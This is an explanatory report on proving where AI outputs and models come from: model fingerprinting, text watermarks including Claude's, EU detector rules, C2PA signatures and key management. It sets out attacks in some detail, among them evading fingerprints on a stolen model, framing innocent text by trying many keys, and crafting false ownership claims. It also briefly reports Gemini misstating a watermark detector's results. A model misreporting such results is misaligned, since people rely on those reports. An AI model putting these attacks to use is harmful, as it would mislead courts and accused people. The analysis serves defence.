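Someone who runs a service on a stolen model can inspect every question and change every reply before sending it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a malicious host could evade ten recently proposed fingerprint schemes while keeping the model useful to customers.

*iSeal* responds by keeping part of the secret outside the model, where a thief with the weights can't find it:

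1. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, equivalent to 128 bits. It uses the key to generate a small neural network, called the encoder, which turns a text into what looks like a random string.
2. The authority chooses a set of texts. The owner encodes them and trains the model to recover each text from its encoded form. An error-correcting code protects the answer against some damage.
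3. In a dispute, a judge encodes one of the texts, sends the string to the suspect service and decodes the reply.
4. The judge compares the result with the original text. If the two are similar enough, the judge concludes that the service runs the owner's model.

The judge uses a different text in each dispute. A thief who has seen an ordinary fingerprint pair can train the model to forget it. With *iSeal*, the model has learned a general rule for undoing the encoding, so training it to forget one example shouldn't make it forget the others.

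The experiments covered 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters. *iSeal* reports a 100% success rate against more than ten attacks, including attempts to make the model forget a revealed pair and to reword, delete or add parts of its replies. The success rate of earlier methods fell as low as 0%. Wrong keys never worked, even if they differed from the real one in only one place. The training lowered Llama 2 13B's score on a set of language-understanding tests by only one percentage point, but Mistral 7B's score fell from 64% to 55%, a drop that an owner would notice.

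The encoder is probably weaker than its 128-bit key suggests. The researchers couldn't use a standard cipher, because the models almost completely failed to learn to undo one. They used a two-layer linear network instead, and their security proofs also assume a linear encoder. Someone who knows enough pairs of inputs and outputs can usually work out a linear function by solving equations, just as a customer can find the plane of a model's logprobs. A thief's copy of the model decodes every string it receives, so each check gives the thief another pair, but the forgetting experiments gave the thief only one. The researchers say an owner could use a more complex encoder, though the model would take longer to train.

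*iSeal* also does little to hide that the model is being tested. Its questions are strings of apparently random characters, which ordinary customers rarely send. The attacks in the experiments changed the model's replies, but a thief could instead refuse to answer such strings, which would leave the judge with nothing to decode even if the key stayed safe.

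## Who should hold the key, and what happens in a dispute?

Even if nobody can calculate a key, the people who hold it can leak it, misuse it or make mistakes with it. This matters most when someone is accused, such as a student whose university thinks an AI model wrote their essay. The accused usually can't repeat the check, so they have to trust whoever ran it.

The model's developer can keep the key, share it with an appointed third party, or publish it. Publishing an ordinary watermark key has very different effects from publishing the public half of a signature's key pair, so the table lists them separately. The table covers only forgers who have the key, not those who learn to imitate the mark without it.

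| Who can use the checking key | Who can forge | Who can check | Whom an accused person must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer, and anyone it lets use a detector | The developer |
| The developer and a third party | Both | Both, and anyone they let use a detector | Whichever of them runs the check, and both to have guarded the key |
| Everybody (watermark key) | Everybody | Everybody | Everybody, since anyone could have added the mark |
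| Everybody (public key of a signature) | The developer | Everybody | The developer to have guarded the private key |

Who should hold the key depends on the dispute. A developer has little reason to lie about one student's essay, but a strong reason to deny that its model wrote something libelous. In a dispute over model substitution, the provider is the suspect, which is why SUMMARK gives the key to an outside auditor.

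A dishonest developer can make an innocent person's writing appear watermarked without forging any text. If nobody else knows which secret key the developer uses, it can try one key after another on the writing until one gives a high score, then show that key to the judge. With a test that wrongly flags 3 texts in 100,000, this takes about 30,000 tries on average, which a computer could finish within minutes. A developer can rule this out by publishing a dated commitment to its key before any dispute, as Adi and colleagues proposed for fingerprints.

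The developer could then reveal the key to a court's expert, who could check it against the commitment but could also forge the mark from then on. A zero-knowledge proof that the committed key gives the stated score would avoid that risk. The proof should be practical to compute, because a watermark detector does far less computation than a language model.

### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, holds the key to their text watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of Google's SynthID-Text. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the EU AI Act's transparency rules. Claude models launched from 2 August 2026 have it from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. It applies worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

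According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark also covers text from supported models on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The software that picks Claude's words needs either the key or access to a service that computes with it, wherever it runs. Each additional location is another place the key could leak from.

Detection is in private preview. Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses that must check their own Claude outputs also have access. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for the mark. A university could therefore check a student's essay without the student being able to run the same test.

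According to Anthropic, a positive result means only that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. It doesn't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it doesn't show who used Claude or who owns the text. If someone writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the mark throughout, because Claude chose every word.

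Proofreading is less clear-cut. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press releases drafted by people could test positive after Claude has only tidied them up. Anthropic expects light grammar correction to leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detectable. Both could be right, since the result depends on how much Claude rewrites.

A negative result shows even less, because the text may be short, heavily edited, or full of facts and code that left Claude little choice of words. For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may also be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

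Anthropic writes that someone with the key can assign a probability that Claude generated a text. But that probability also depends on how common Claude's writing is among the texts checked. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of Claude's texts and wrongly flags one human text in 1,000. If 100 of 10,000 essays are by Claude, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10, so about one accusation in ten is false. If only 10 are by Claude, it correctly flags 9 and still wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the accusations are false. An accused person would need the detector's error rates to make this calculation, and neither of Anthropic's explanations includes them.

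### What the EU requires of detectors

The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that it can be detected, but leaves the method open. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code of practical steps for complying. The code's roughly 190 signatories include Anthropic and several other large AI companies.

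Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set several requirements that affect disputes:

- *Access.* Companies must offer a free detector to anyone who may come across their content. For plain text they may restrict it to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable, but only until better methods are available.
- *Results.* The detector must indicate whether it found a watermark, signed metadata or something else. Users must be able to download a digitally signed result that contains a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp.
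- *Accuracy.* Companies must measure error rates on content of different kinds and lengths. The Code requires these to be low but sets no maximum.
- *Attacks.* They must test whether someone can copy, remove or alter a mark. The Code encourages them to limit how often people can query the detector.
- *Continuity.* A new detector must still recognise old marks. A company that stops offering its detector without a replacement must hand it over to the authorities that supervise the market.

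The signed result would be useful to an accused student, because the university couldn't invent or alter it. But the signature only shows that Anthropic's detector gave this result for this text, not that the result is correct.

The rules on access also conflict somewhat with the advice on limiting queries. Media, researchers, fact-checkers and civil society groups must get free access with no limit on requests. Someone who joined one of these groups, or took over a member's account, could use the detector to improve a forgery without hitting a daily limit. Companies therefore need to check carefully whom they admit.

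By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can agree on a common way to route a file to the right company's detector, add a public signpost to the content that names the detector to use, or build a shared detector. Routing and signposts let each company keep its own key. A shared detector could give one operator several companies' keys, and a single leak would then affect all of them.

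Companies may test their detectors against their own benchmarks and do not have to involve outside experts. But the supervising authorities can demand the test records and access to the detector, so an authority with good technical staff could act as the independent third party in a serious dispute.

### Signed metadata in files

The Code normally requires images, audio, video and documents to carry both a watermark and digitally signed metadata. The obvious format for the metadata is C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, takes the Code's references to metadata standards to mean C2PA and a related format.

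When Claude produces a supported file, such as a PNG image, Anthropic's software attaches a signed C2PA note recording that Claude made or processed it. Any program that supports C2PA can check the signature, so an accused person doesn't have to ask Anthropic to do it.

A signature is much harder to forge than a watermark but easier to remove. A screenshot or a change of format removes the signed note, and plain text can't carry one. The Code requires companies to protect the signing key, but makes an exception for models that run on the user's own computer, where there may be no secure place to keep it. A user who extracted the key could sign anything.

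Someone could also misuse a genuine signature. Because Claude's note covers files that Claude only processed, someone could try to discredit a real photograph by having Claude convert it and then circulating the new copy. The note would be valid and accurate, but many people would take it to mean that the photograph was fake. An earlier copy of the photograph would be the best defence.

### Five politicians' images

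A detector can also cause a dispute even when its owner is honest. In October 2026, two weeks after Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images said this was wrong. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

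Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", but the case is not evidence that anyone forged Google's watermark. A detector can make a mistake without any forgery. The label and the denial can also both be true, for example if somebody used an AI tool to sharpen a genuine photograph before the politician received it. "Made or edited" covers both a completely invented scene and a small retouch, and the difference would matter a great deal to a politician's reputation.

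The politicians could deny the detector's result, but they couldn't settle the question by recomputing it, because Google holds the key and the detector's parameters. A fact-checking organisation found the pattern, but only Google could change the tool.

Earlier cases involved Google's Gemini chatbot, which paraphrases the detector's results for users. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) reported that the White House had posted a photograph of an arrested activist that had been altered with Google's AI. Google had confirmed that SynthID found its watermark, but Gemini gave contradictory answers about the same image. The reporters also had independent evidence from the activist's lawyer, who was at the arrest and said the activist was not crying, although the image showed her in tears.

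Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini's result for a video contradicted its earlier one. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested Gemini on an entirely AI-generated picture of two American politicians with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini's response described the mascot as an addition to a real photograph of the politicians.

In cases like these, the watermark check may have worked but the chatbot misreported its result. A signed result straight from the detector, as the Code requires, would remove that source of error, but it wouldn't help if the detector itself was wrong.

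### False claims of ownership

A developer falsely accused of theft has to worry about how the accuser chose the secret questions. The false claims by Liu and colleagues, which need no access to the suspect model, take four steps:

1. The accuser trains a model of their own, and several more for the same task.
2. They take ordinary images and distort each one slightly, so that all these models get it wrong.
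3. They use the distorted images as the secret questions and the wrong labels as the secret answers, and publish a dated commitment to them.
4. They wait until someone else releases a model for the same task, and accuse that developer of theft.

To find a good distortion, the accuser looks for an image $\hat{x}$, close to the original, that maximises

$$L(F_A(\hat{x}), y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(F_i(\hat{x}), y)$$

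where $F_A$ is the accuser's main model, $F_1, \dots, F_n$ are the additional ones, and $L$ measures how far a model's answer is from the true label $y$. Models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so an image that misleads ten of them will often mislead an eleventh that doesn't exist yet.

Liu and colleagues considered two thresholds for the share of answers that must match. The strict one is based on how often copies of a model match, and the moderate one is halfway between the match rates of copies and independent models. The table shows the results for the scheme by Adi and colleagues, with 100 questions. As far as anyone outside Amazon can tell, the suspect model in each case differed from the accuser's in design and training data.

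| Suspect model | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold | Answers matched by the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 29% | 48% | 94% |
| ImageNet classifier (ten classes) | 23.5% | 32% | 73% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 42% | 59% | 68% |

The claim against Amazon's model took less than two and a half hours on one graphics chip, not counting the time to train the accuser's main model. The accuser's model doesn't have to be very accurate either. At the moderate threshold, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86% accuracy.

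*FIT-Print* responds with targeted fingerprints. False accusations are harder to make if the suspect model has to give particular wrong answers rather than any wrong answer. But in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, false claims also succeeded against schemes with this requirement, so it isn't sufficient by itself.

The judge can also test the evidence on models that are certainly innocent. For example, the judge could train five models independently and put the accuser's questions to them. If the results would identify all five as stolen, the judge should reject the evidence. An accuser might get around this by querying the judge's models during earlier disputes and designing questions that don't flag them as stolen. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive.

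This test depends on timestamps. If the accuser may write the questions after the suspect model appears, they can query that model to find questions that fit only it. The judge's five models would then pass, and the false claim would look sound. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamped commitment.

Having the judge write the questions would be better. The owner deposits a dated commitment to the model itself, and the judge derives the fingerprint from it only if there is a dispute, so the accuser cannot choose convenient questions. This suits fingerprints that the judge can find in a finished model. If the owner has to train the answers into the model, the judge must supply the questions before training for every model the owner releases, although very few will ever be disputed.

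An innocent developer can also train a model to resist distorted images. This cut the match for the CIFAR-10 classifier from 94% to 32.5%, which is below the strict threshold but above the moderate one. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and training took at least three times as long.

All of these experiments used image classifiers, and the accuser needed data similar to the suspect's training data. A language model can answer a question in far more ways than a classifier with ten labels, so a match on a specific answer should be much harder to arrange in advance. But a judge who accepts undated evidence gives up this advantage, because an accuser can simply record the suspect model's answers.

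### Depositing the ellipse with a third party

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that a company could give the parameters of its model's last layers to a trusted third party, which could check whether logprobs lie on the model's ellipse. A customer who suspected a reseller could go to this third party instead of the company. A dated deposit would also stop the company from disowning an output later by producing different parameters.

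The third party would have to be very trustworthy, because it could forge outputs as well as check them. If it confirmed that a model had produced certain logprobs, an accused company could reply that the third party had forged them. The company can forge them too, so a judge couldn't tell from the logprobs alone who was lying.

The company would also have to hand over its output layer, which OpenAI and Google have changed their APIs to protect. It would need to deposit the layer again after every update. The third party should test each deposit against outputs from the live service, since a company could deposit the wrong layer by accident or on purpose. A deposit might still be worthwhile when a neutral party needs to check a reseller's API records.

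### What a leaked key does to the evidence

When a watermark key leaks, anyone who gets it can write text that passes the check. This ruins the key for future evidence and also affects past evidence, because text carries no reliable date. A forger in 2028 could use a key from 2026 and claim that the text is two years old. A person whose text did come from the model can also claim that someone forged the mark.

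Old evidence remains good if someone can show that the text existed before the leak. The signed results that the Code requires would be very useful for showing this. If a newspaper checked a text in 2026 and kept the result, the hash identifies the text and the timestamp shows when it carried the mark. But the company has to know when the key leaked. If it discovers in June that a former employee may have copied the key at any time since January, it can no longer rely on results from those five months.

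Replacing the key regularly, known as key rotation, limits the damage. Text marked with the new key is trustworthy again, and a forger who had learned the old key's patterns from marked outputs has to start over. If the detector reports which key it found, a text that carries the 2026 key but mentions an event from 2028 was obviously forged or edited later.

However, rotation can't make the old key safe. The company still needs it to check old texts, and the Code requires new detectors to recognise old marks. A forger who avoids mentioning recent events can therefore keep using the old key indefinitely. After a leak, the company should attach a warning to any match with that key and ask for separate proof of the text's age.

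Each additional key also gives the detector another chance to be wrong. If a company changes its key every month for five years, the detector has to try 60 keys. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 per key, the chance that an innocent text matches at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.999^{60} \approx 5.8\%$$

To bring the total false-positive rate back to about one in 1,000, the company would have to allow a rate of only one in 60,000 per key. The length of text needed grows logarithmically as this rate falls, so the detector would need about 60% more text. Monthly changes would make short texts harder to attribute. Knowing roughly when the disputed text was written would help, because the detector could try only the keys from that period.

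Rotation works much better for digital signatures. Checking an old signature requires only the public key, so the company can destroy each private key after retiring it, leaving nothing to steal. If a private key leaks while still in use, the company can revoke it and keep relying on older signatures, provided an independent service timestamped them. A timestamp from the signer's own computer isn't enough, because whoever stole the key could backdate a forgery.
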